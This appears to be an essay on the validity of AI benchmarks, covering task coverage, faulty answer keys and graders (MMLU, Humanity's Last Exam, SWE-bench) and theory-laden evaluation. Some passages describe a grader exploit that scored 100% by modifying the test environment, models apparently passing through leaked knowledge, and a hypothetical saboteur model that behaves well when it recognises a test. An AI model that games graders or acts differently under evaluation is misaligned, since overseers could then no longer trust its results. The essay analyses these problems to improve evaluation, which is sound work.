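Many benchmarks for AI agents are meant to show how well agents can do people's jobs. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match a sample of tasks from 43 such benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total, to the US government's classification of jobs. Together the benchmarks touch 56.5% of the areas of work and 85.4% of the skills.

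Coverage looks much worse when we count tasks instead of categories. Designers put most of their effort into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management gets 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of management work is digital, and legal work gets 0.3%, although 70% of it is digital. Wang and colleagues think that designers prefer tasks that are easy to specify and check. They also acknowledge that people use software in nearly every kind of work, so progress in programming could help elsewhere. But *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) cites a survey in which 88% of people who used AI at work had non-technical jobs.

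OpenAI's GDPval is a deliberate attempt at broader coverage. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they chose its tasks:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those that are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60% of the tasks are. This gave 44 occupations.
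3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, with 30 tasks for each occupation.
4. Other experts reviewed every task, including how representative it was of the occupation.

The last step resembles what an exam board's reviewers do. GDPval leaves out manual work, tasks that need private data or a company's own software, and tasks that involve communicating with other people. Its instructions are complete from the start, whereas in most jobs part of the work is finding out what the client wants. Since every occupation has the same number of tasks, a plain average gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one, just as test C gives equal weight to each kind of request. *JobBench* (2026) objects to selecting tasks mainly by economic value because this treats AI as a replacement for workers, but that is a dispute about which domain matters.

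A common objection to coverage figures is that people can draw categories wherever they like. Every percentage that Wang and colleagues give for areas of work is a multiple of 1/23, so they seem to have counted the 23 broad job families at the top of the classification. GDPval has tasks in 11 of these, or 47.8%, and no other benchmark in their study has tasks in more. One level down, the classification has 743 occupations that involve computer use. If each GDPval task counts only towards the occupation it came from, GDPval has tasks in 44 of them, or about 6%. The tasks are the same in both cases, so a coverage percentage means very little unless we know how fine the categories are.

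One alternative is to take the categories from inside a model. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can label as concepts. In a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, step-by-step mathematics was among the concepts that prompts from the website Chatbot Arena covered best, and rejecting inappropriate requests was among those they covered worst. Nobody had to draw up a list of topics, but the concepts still depend on the choice of model and autoencoder.

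### Comparing benchmarks with real traffic

A more direct method is to compare a test with records of what people ask chatbots. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 questions that people had asked chatbots with ClimaQA, a set of questions that language models generated from climate-science textbooks. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA. About 60% of ClimaQA's questions were requests to look up a fact, compared with roughly 20% of users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which ClimaQA barely covers. Even among questions about atmospheric science, the two sets differed in the kind of help requested.

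ClimaQA was designed to test graduate-level knowledge of climate science. The mismatch matters little for a claim about that knowledge, but it matters a great deal if a company uses the score to claim that its chatbot answers the public's climate questions well.

Designers can avoid such mismatches by drawing items from real traffic, but they often filter the traffic afterwards. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel et al., 2026) describes two examples. WildBench's designers selected 1,024 challenging requests from over a million conversations. RealClawBench's 281 tasks come from programmers' sessions with AI agents, but its designers kept only tasks for which they could write an automatic check. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, notes that coverage depends on both the source of the data and the filtering.

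K-Bench comes closer to random sampling than most benchmarks do. Brueckner and colleagues work for K-Dense, a company that runs an AI agent for scientists. They drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 on its service and gave each user's first message, with its attachments, to nine models. Some models refused some requests on safety grounds, so the researchers kept only the 178 requests that all nine completed, to compare the models on the same set.

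The filter makes the comparison between models fairer, but the 178 requests it leaves are no longer a random sample of the traffic. Every model failed to solve the same 22 of these requests (12.4%). We do not know how the models would have done under the same rules on the 22 requests that the filter removed, so the share of the original 200 that no model could solve may be anywhere from 11% to 22%. The filter also removes the requests that would reveal the most about refusals.

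Even a perfect random sample represents only the traffic it came from. *How2Everything* (2026) sorted the conversations in two widely used public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, by type of request. The mix of requests differed systematically from the one OpenAI reports for ChatGPT, probably because both collections come from free public websites rather than a regular product.

### Lists of hazards

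Safety benchmarks are harder to compare with real traffic because red-team prompts do not look much like ordinary requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two well-known sets of these prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries. On a measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. A measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same result.

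This is a serious problem for a claim about everyday use, but not necessarily for a test of resistance to attack, because attackers do not write ordinary requests either. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that researchers could use to determine how well the benchmarks represent such attacks.

Designers therefore usually start from a list of hazards. AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in 2024, has 12 categories, including violent crime, hate, self-harm and unqualified professional advice. A working group from companies, universities and other organisations agreed on the list. For AIR-Bench 2024, Yi Zeng and colleagues instead collected the risks named in eight government regulations and 16 company policies, sorted them into 314 narrow categories, and produced 5,694 prompts to test for them.

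The AIR-Bench list contains only harms that regulators and companies had already prohibited, so it is useful for checking compliance but omits any harm that nobody had written a rule against. A working group's list is similarly limited to what its members thought of and could agree on. Both benchmarks mainly test how a model responds to a single harmful request. They do not cover an agent that deletes a customer's files halfway through a long task when nobody asked it to do anything harmful.

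AIR-Bench also shows why a few items do not cover a category. It has about 18 prompts for each of its 314 categories. If a model passes all 18 in one category, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is still about 15%, even if the prompts are a random sample of prompts from that category.

More items of the same type would not necessarily help. Diddee and colleagues ranked models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism, then on items about the same topic from a benchmark in which models choose the best continuation of a text. Some of the best models on the first set were close to the worst on the second. Items that a designer labels "Hindu religion" can therefore require at least two different skills.

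### Does coverage predict detection?

Many people want broad coverage because they expect a broad test to find more failures. For decades, software engineers have studied whether it does, using measures of how much of a program's code the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements run, and decision coverage is the share of branches. A test cannot find a bug in code it never runs, so higher coverage ought to help.

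Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five large Java programs. They built 31,000 suites by drawing tests at random from those the programs' developers had written, with 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on). For each suite they measured the coverage and the share of planted faults, or mutants, that it caught. Across suites of all sizes, the correlation between the two was high, at 0.79 or more for every program.

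Larger suites run more code and also catch more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes then compared only suites of the same size. The correlation between coverage and mutants caught fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero for the program Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI. The correlation was generally low when they counted only mutants in the code that a suite had run. High coverage thus shows that a suite runs a lot of code, but not that it checks the code carefully. They recommend using coverage to find neglected parts of a program, but not as a target.

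Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, dispute this method. Developers write each test for a purpose, such as trying a new feature, so suites drawn at random to a fixed size are a poor model of what they do. Fixing the size also removes much of the variation in coverage that the study needs. In the extreme case where the number of tests completely determined the coverage, all suites of the same size would have the same coverage, and the study could not measure a correlation.

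Chen and colleagues also show that a correlation can look weak for purely mathematical reasons. In one example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect a real fault, so a suite made of a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. At that success rate, the correlation between a suite's score and whether it detects the fault cannot exceed about 0.56, even if the score predicts detection as well as possible. This is a strong objection to studies of single faults, including the one by Papadakis and colleagues on mutation scores. It applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of many mutants a suite caught rather than whether it caught one fault.

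Another 2014 study, by Gopinath and colleagues, found a strong correlation between statement coverage and mutants caught in 250 Java projects. Accounting for size did not improve its predictions. The study compared different projects, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites for the same program. A well-tested project may have high coverage and catch many faults because its developers are careful, even if covering a few more lines of code would add little.

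Researchers have tried to apply the idea to neural networks. Ordinary code coverage is useless there because a single image can run nearly all of a network's code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above some threshold.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that generating images to raise neuron coverage led to tests that found fewer failures, looked less natural and produced less varied outputs. A neuron does not have a separate job the way a line of code usually does, so activating a new one may not test any new behaviour.

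### Where failures cluster

Whether categories help a test find failures depends on where the failures are. Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor examined this in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). Suppose a tester divides the domain into classes, class i has a failure rate of θᵢ, and the tester picks nᵢ items at random from it. The chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ,

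where Π means that we multiply the terms for all the classes. The table compares one item from each of ten classes with ten items picked at random from real use.

| Where the failures are | One item per class | Ten random items |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equally common classes always fails | 100% | 65% |
| All ten equally common classes fail 10% of the time | 65% | 65% |
| One class with 91% of use fails 10% of the time, and the others never fail | 10% | 61% |

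Dividing the domain helps in the first case because the failures fill one class. It doesn't help in the second, where the classes are unrelated to the failures, or in the third, where the tester uses nine out of ten items on classes with no failures. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing a domain gives little advantage over random testing unless some classes have unusually high failure rates.

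Dividing the domain into classes can never lower the chance of finding a failure if the number of items in each class is proportional to its share of use, but the gain may be small. The shop's test A, which is proportional, has a 0.13% chance of finding no failures, compared with 0.17% for 300 messages picked at random from all traffic.

This result partly answers the objection that people can draw categories at will. Categories are good for finding failures if they separate cases with high failure rates from cases with low ones, and evaluators can check whether theirs do. Software gives some reason to expect that such categories exist, since Inozemtseva and Holmes note that a few components usually contain most of the faults in an object-oriented program. AI models' failures can cluster in areas much narrower than a topic. In *Humanity's First Exam*, one question accounted for most of the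 failures in its family, although the others were close variants of it.

### Finding bugs and estimating reliability

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini distinguished debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from operational testing, which samples from real use to estimate how often the program will fail. They argued that debug testing should be judged by how reliable the program is after the repairs rather than by how many failures the tests find. Finding a fault that users hardly ever encounter adds to the count, but fixing it barely improves reliability.

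Suppose that, for each kind of request, a single defect in the shop's assistant causes all the failures, and that the staff fix a defect completely once they see it cause a failure. Before testing, the assistant fails on 210 of every 10,000 messages: 90 routine, 90 unusual and 30 dangerous. To find the average number of failures that remain after the fixes, we multiply each of the three figures by the chance that the test misses the defect behind those failures, then add the results. For test A this gives 90 × 0.99²⁷⁰ + 90 × 0.9²⁷ + 30 × 0.7³, or about 21.

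| Test | Expected failures found | Failures left per 10,000 messages | The same, if a dangerous failure counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 210 | 3,180 |
| A | 6 | 21 | 1,040 |
| B | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| C | 41 | 33 | 33 |

Test B finds by far the most failures, but using it leaves the assistant much less reliable than using the other tests, because it leads to a fix for only the defect that affects the fewest messages. Test A covers real use best and leaves the assistant most reliable.

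The most serious objection to usage weights is that they hide rare harms, and the last column supports it. Test A includes so few dangerous requests that it often misses the dangerous defect. If revealing a customer's account details is 100 times as bad as giving a wrong delivery date, A becomes the worst of the three tests. It becomes worse than test C once a dangerous failure is about twice as bad as another failure, and worse than test B at about 16 times.

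The staff can answer this objection by weighting each kind of request by its frequency and by how harmful a failure would be, and by reporting the failure rate for each kind separately. They can read the frequencies from the message log, but they have to decide for themselves how much worse a dangerous failure is than other failures.

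## How theory decides what counts as a failure

The figures for the shop's three tests assumed that the grader makes no mistakes. Real graders make mistakes, and even a careful one relies on assumptions about what a right answer looks like. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its meaning depends on theoretical assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) illustrates this with a thermometer. A doctor who reads 39°C and concludes that a patient has a fever assumes that a thermometer of this kind, used in this way, indicates body temperature. If that assumption is false, the reading does not support the conclusion, whether or not the doctor has ever thought about the assumption.

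People use the term "theory-laden" for at least three claims. One is that theory directs what scientists look for. In Thomas Kuhn's example, a follower of Aristotle watching a pendulum would have measured the stone's weight, the height of its release and the time it took to come to rest, while Galileo would have measured the pendulum's length, the angle and the time per swing. A second is that theory gives observation terms their meaning, so a scientist who thinks heat is a fluid and one who thinks it is the motion of particles may both report a "temperature" and mean different things. A third is that instruments rest on theories. A mercury thermometer shows only the height of a column of mercury, and converting that to a temperature requires assumptions about how mercury expands.

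All of this applies to benchmarks. A designer who thinks of programming as fixing bugs will probably not write items about which bugs are worth fixing. Two evaluators can both call a model "safe" when one means it refuses dangerous requests and the other means its answers do no harm. A grader is also an instrument, because it converts a response into a pass or a failure on the assumption that certain features indicate success.

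### What a missed item refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a single hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. If the predicted result does not occur, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic does not show which. In Leverrier's two cases, the prediction for Uranus failed because the assumed number of planets was wrong, and the prediction for Mercury failed because Newton's theory was wrong.

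Scientists therefore have to judge what to blame. Siegel and Silins, in *Theory Dependence and Observation*, give the example of a student who repeats a famous experiment and gets the wrong value for the speed of light. The student should suspect the experiment rather than the accepted value. But someone who believes all swans are white and then sees a black one should normally give up the belief.

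A missed benchmark item raises the same question. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how long they have to return a kettle, and the grader marks the answer wrong.

| Candidate for blame | What may have happened | How the staff can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It misread the shop's rule | Rule out the other four |
| Prompt | The instructions left out the returns policy | Add the policy and ask again |
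| Tools | The assistant could not look up the delivery date | Give it access to the order record |
| Answer key | The shop changed the deadline after the staff wrote the key | Compare the key with the current policy |
| Grader | A program looked for "30 days" and rejected "thirty days" | Have a person read the answer |

Whether a failure caused by a bad prompt or a missing tool counts against the system depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about what the model can do, the evaluators should fix the prompt or add the tool and run the test again. If the claim is about the assistant that customers use, the failure counts, because the prompt and tools are part of that system. A failure caused by a wrong answer key or a faulty grader doesn't count in either case.

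The better a model is, the more likely it is that the key or the grader is at fault. Let a be the share of items that the model answers correctly, and e the share on which the key or grader rejects correct answers. Suppose that these are independent and that no wrong answer ever passes. The recorded failure rate is then (1 − a) + ae, and the part ae consists of correct answers. With e at 5%, the results are:

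| Items the model answers correctly | Recorded failure rate | Share of recorded failures that are correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 24.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 99% | 6.0% | 83% |

Judging a test by the failures it finds can be misleading when models are strong, because a benchmark with a carelessly made answer key will look more demanding than one with an accurate key.

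### Errors in the answer key

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was a standard test of language models for several years. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked, including a suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

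When the faulty virology questions were removed, the largest Llama 3.1 model's score rose from 57% to 93%, and its rank rose from 16th to joint first. The change in rank is less informative than the change in score, because only 43 of the 100 questions were sound and one question separated 93% from 91%. Gema and colleagues also found subjects in which models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model that agrees with a wrong answer key may have memorised it, so a pass can be as misleading as a failure.

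Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has had similar problems. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the exam's chemistry and biology answers against published research and found that about 29% were incorrect or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*). The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

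The designers probably made this worse by looking for questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and a model correctly answers 80% of them. The model is marked wrong on all 50 questions with wrong keys and on 190 of the other 950. If the designers keep only these 240 questions, the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

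Some answer keys are defensible but depend on a convention that the question does not state. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives the example of a question on metal fatigue that requires a maximum number of loading cycles. The key assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that uses 1 million is marked wrong. The researchers also found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

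Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam, passing 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and classing the other 689 as uncertain. Many of the faults on their list concern the explanation that accompanies an answer, so a revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong.

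Some of this gain could come from the method of correction. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each question eight times and compared their answers with the key. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they leaned towards the models' answer when they were unsure, scores would rise even where the old key was right. Experts who chose an answer before seeing the models' answers would avoid this problem.

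### Tests that reject correct programs and accept wrong ones

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model writes a patch, and a program grades it by running tests that mostly come from the developers' fix, which the model has not seen. Scoring therefore rests on the assumption that a patch is correct if, and only if, it passes those tests.

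In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, according to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI then selected 500 of the tasks that passed the screening and called them SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the task, so a correct patch fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. One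 task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, are faulty. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models seemed to have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it used what it knew of the project's later release notes to recall a parameter that the tests required but the task had not explicitly asked for. Passing such a task is better evidence that the model had seen the solution than that it can program well.

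OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, describes two separate reviews of the 731 public tasks. One, by AI agents and a researcher, judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the other, by engineers, judged 249 to be broken.

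The best model passed 587 of those 731 tasks (80.3%). Only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of faults, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, which could account for that many passes but leaves at least 26 unexplained. The model may have guessed what the tests checked for, or it may have seen the original fixes.

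Tests can also accept wrong patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the grader ran only the test files the developers had changed in their own fix. When they ran all of each project's tests on patches from three AI tools, 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed. They also generated tests to compare each patch with the developers' version, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently.

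A bug can have more than one good fix, so a patch that differs from the developers' may still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and found 28.6% of them certainly wrong. One patch stopped a program from rejecting valid coordinates by switching off the check in some cases, which also made the program accept invalid ones. They estimate that weak tests raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points overall.

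### Changing the grader

METR (2026) kept the patches the same but changed how they were graded. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025 without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had adopted.

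The maintainers' pass rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the tests'. The maintainers also rejected patches for poor style, so the gap does not show that the tests were wrong about whether the patches worked. A poorly styled patch that fixes the bug counts as a success if the claim is about solving bugs, but as a failure if the claim is about producing code that projects will accept.

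METR also asked maintainers to review 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 bug reports, and found only one report where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether they had. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. METR's sample was also small, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

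Grading errors in both directions can distort comparisons between models, because they don't necessarily cancel out. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that solves 70% of the tasks would score 0.76 × 0.70 + 0.085 × 0.30, or about 56%, and one that solves 10% would score about 15%. The first score is too low and the second too high, so the models would look more alike than they are. The error rates are uncertain because they come from 30 tasks, an AI model decided which patches were correct, and Datacurve has a rival benchmark.

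*What Counts as Attack Success?* showed that changing the judge changes safety results too. The judge's theory of harm affects what counts as a failure. If a model gives instructions for a poison but names an ingredient that would make it harmless, one judge may fail the answer because the model complied with the request, while another may pass it because the instructions wouldn't work.

### Prompts and tools

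GPT-4 Turbo scored low before the Naptime project changed its scaffolding, an extreme case of a fault in the tools that looked like a fault in the model. Smaller effects are common. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly after a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. It also tells models in the prompt not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a function, update the tests to match and then fail when the grader runs the original tests.

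Zhang and colleagues measured how much the harness, their word for the software around a model, affects the graders that the model writes. They asked one model, GLM-5.2, to write graders for other agents' work using seven different harnesses. They measured agreement with the official graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a set of customer-service tasks, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.73.

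They then added their own aids to one of the harnesses, Claude Code, including a list of the evidence the grader would be able to see and nine short rules for writing the grader. On a set of command-line tasks, kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.59 with the same underlying model. The low scores on those tasks came mainly from cases where the model delivered no grader, which counted as disagreement. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken these cases for poor judgement.

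A success shows that a model can do a task, even with a poor prompt, but a failure is evidence that it can't only if the prompt and tools were good enough. This is hard to establish because someone may later find a better prompt. A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous therefore always depends on an assumption about how well the testers tried.

### The circularity charge

An audit could find the faults described so far. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that others are much harder to see. Every benchmark implements a theory of the capability it tests, and it cannot detect what that theory omits. Researchers then design systems to do well on the benchmark, and gradually come to think of the capability as whatever the benchmark measures.

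Kalaitzidis distinguishes this loop from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable when people make it a target. Goodhart's law assumes that what people want stays the same while the measure stops tracking it. In the loop, people's idea of what they want also changes.

To break the loop, Kalaitzidis proposes an audit in four steps:

1. State the capability that someone claims a system has.
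2. Identify the theoretical assumptions that define this capability.
3. Work out what those assumptions require of the system and its environment.
4. Check whether the benchmark can distinguish a system that meets these requirements from one that succeeds in some other way.

The paper applies this audit to a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for systems that learn on their own from the world. They suggest counting how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. But cybernetics, one of the traditions they draw on, defines learning as correcting errors in real time through feedback from the environment. A system might match the human figures without learning in this way. Kalaitzidis would interrupt the feedback to see whether learning suffers.

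The criticism is right that a test with no items about compassion cannot reveal a lack of it. But it is too strong if it means that a test built on a theory can never count against that theory. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he measured the electron's charge in his oil-drop experiment, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he could still have obtained results showing that it does not. People can also notice what a benchmark omits by looking at how systems behave in use.

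The fourth step is also very demanding. Any fixed set of questions fails it, because a stored list of the right answers would pass the test without any ability. That is a serious defect if the claim is about how a system learns, but if the claim is that a program can fill in tax returns, its method hardly matters as long as it keeps working on new returns. Kalaitzidis accepts that the audit applies only to claims about mechanisms. Kalaitzidis also says that researchers should reject the framework if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well, but does not make that comparison in the paper.

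### Stating the theory

*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a less drastic remedy, which is for evaluators to state what they mean by capability. It argues that a score is always an inference, because treating it as evidence of capability presupposes some idea of what being capable means. Its experiments also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions.

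Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions, each in four wordings. The model answers 60 questions correctly in every wording, 30 in two of the four wordings, and 10 in none. If being capable means succeeding however the question is worded, the score is 60%. If it means the average chance of success, the score is 75%, and if it means succeeding in at least one wording, the score is 90%. All three definitions are reasonable, but a company choosing a customer-service model needs the first or second score, and someone checking for a dangerous ability needs the third.

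*Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) offers a short form for recording such assumptions. It begins with Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorder Association introduced to support people with eating disorders and withdrew in 2023 after it gave advice about losing weight and cutting calories. Many tests of empathy would not have revealed this problem, because they only measure whether a model can recognise emotions.

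The card has sections for the theory, the components of the capability that the test exercises, the task and its scoring, and the conclusions that the score supports. One example is a test in which a model reads about someone's situation and picks an emotion from a list. The theory on the card divides empathy into sharing feelings, distinguishing oneself from others, taking another's perspective and regulating one's emotions. The card lists perspective taking as the only component the test exercises, so a buyer would know that a high score is not evidence of the other three.

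Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge that a stated assumption may still be wrong, and that two people may fill in the same card differently. A card also does little to expose assumptions that people don't know they are making. For example, SWE-bench's designers probably didn't realize they were assuming that every correct patch must contain a function called "get_annotation", so they would not have written it on a card.

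### Two readings of a clean result

Explicit assumptions matter most in safety testing, where people with different theories can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Suppose two evaluators both start with a 20% probability that a new model would sabotage its developer's work. They run 1,000 test scenarios, and the model behaves well in all of them. One evaluator thinks that the scenarios had a 95% chance of exposing a saboteur. The other thinks that a saboteur would probably recognise the test and behave, so the chance was only 10%. If an honest model always passes, Bayes' theorem gives the following probabilities of sabotage:

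- First evaluator: (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80), or about 1%.
- Second evaluator: (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80), or about 18%.

They agree about every transcript but disagree about how severe the test was. They might also have disagreed if the model had sabotaged something in an artificial scenario. One might have seen a real tendency, and the other a model playing along with what it took to be fiction.

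Testing the assumption on which the two evaluators disagree would do more to settle this than running another 1,000 scenarios of the same kind, which would help little. Researchers could train some models both to sabotage work and to recognise tests, then count how many the scenarios expose. The first evaluator should expect them to expose nearly all of these models, and the second should expect very few. However, flaws that are trained in deliberately may again differ from natural ones.

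### When the assumptions do no harm

Many philosophers now doubt that theory-ladenness is a problem in itself. Relying on the assumptions behind an observation does no harm if they are true, and without them we could not read a number in a notebook as a temperature. But evaluators rarely know in advance that their assumptions are true, so a more useful condition is that someone has tested them independently of the claim at issue.

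The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute in early nuclear physics between two laboratories over whether certain elements gave off particles under bombardment. At one, Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes and reported many. James Chadwick, from the rival laboratory, visited and secretly altered the equipment on some runs so that no particles could reach the screen. The assistants still reported flashes at nearly the same rate. This showed, without assuming which laboratory was right, that their reports were unreliable.

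AI evaluators can do the same by giving a grader work whose quality they already know. The graders in *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, accepted all 85 valid solutions that differed from the reference and rejected all 21 empty submissions. By the rule of three, the 85 acceptances suggest that the graders reject fewer than about 4% of valid alternatives, at least among similar ones. Empty submissions are easy to reject, however. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. It worked because the official graders ran their tests in an environment that the submission could modify.

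Answer keys need evidence from outside the models they are used to grade. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) flagged exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key, then checked them against the original exam materials and confirmed two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam. The models' answers only determined which questions were checked, so the corrections did not depend on the models being right. However, this method would miss any error that the models shared with the key. HLE-Verified is less independent of the models, because its experts considered model answers as part of their evidence.

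The clearest case is *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software and prove that it meets a specification. An agent that suspects an item is faulty can submit a machine-checked proof that no program could meet the item's specification. The proof shows that the item is at fault rather than the agent, whatever anyone thinks of the agent's ability. This method cannot catch a specification that describes the wrong behavior if some program can still meet it.

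When evaluators cannot test an assumption independently, they can vary it and see how much the result changes. METR did this by counting a patch as a success if the maintainers considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. By this measure, the models still scored about half as high as they had on the tests, so this result does not depend on the maintainers' exact standard.

Tests for dangerous abilities meet the condition when they find something, because a working attack on a program counts as a success under any theory of how to prompt a model. If they find nothing, the result depends on the assumption that the testers tried hard enough, which is usually untested. Tests of alignment are the furthest from meeting the condition, because they assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, and a model that intends to misbehave would have a reason to behave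 differently when tested. Records of the model's behavior in real use are more independent evidence, provided that the model did not mistake that use for a test.

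## Which cases a claim is about

When a model fails a test item, its developer can blame the model, the prompt or the grader, or reply that the claim being tested never covered cases of that kind. Suppose a shop advertises that its assistant answers customers reliably, and the assistant then tells someone to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner. The shop might say it only meant questions about orders. To tell whether that is a fair clarification or an excuse, we need to know what determines which cases a claim covers.

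### Laws and their intended applications

*Structuralism in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) describes the philosopher Joseph Sneed's argument, from the 1970s, that a physical theory has two parts, a core and a set of intended applications. The core contains the theory's concepts and laws. The intended applications are the parts of the world that physicists use the core to explain, predict or control. For Newton's mechanics, the core includes the second law of motion (force equals mass times acceleration), and the intended applications include the solar system and the tides. The theory's empirical claim is that its intended applications fit its laws. Two physicists who accept the same laws but apply them to different things therefore make different claims.

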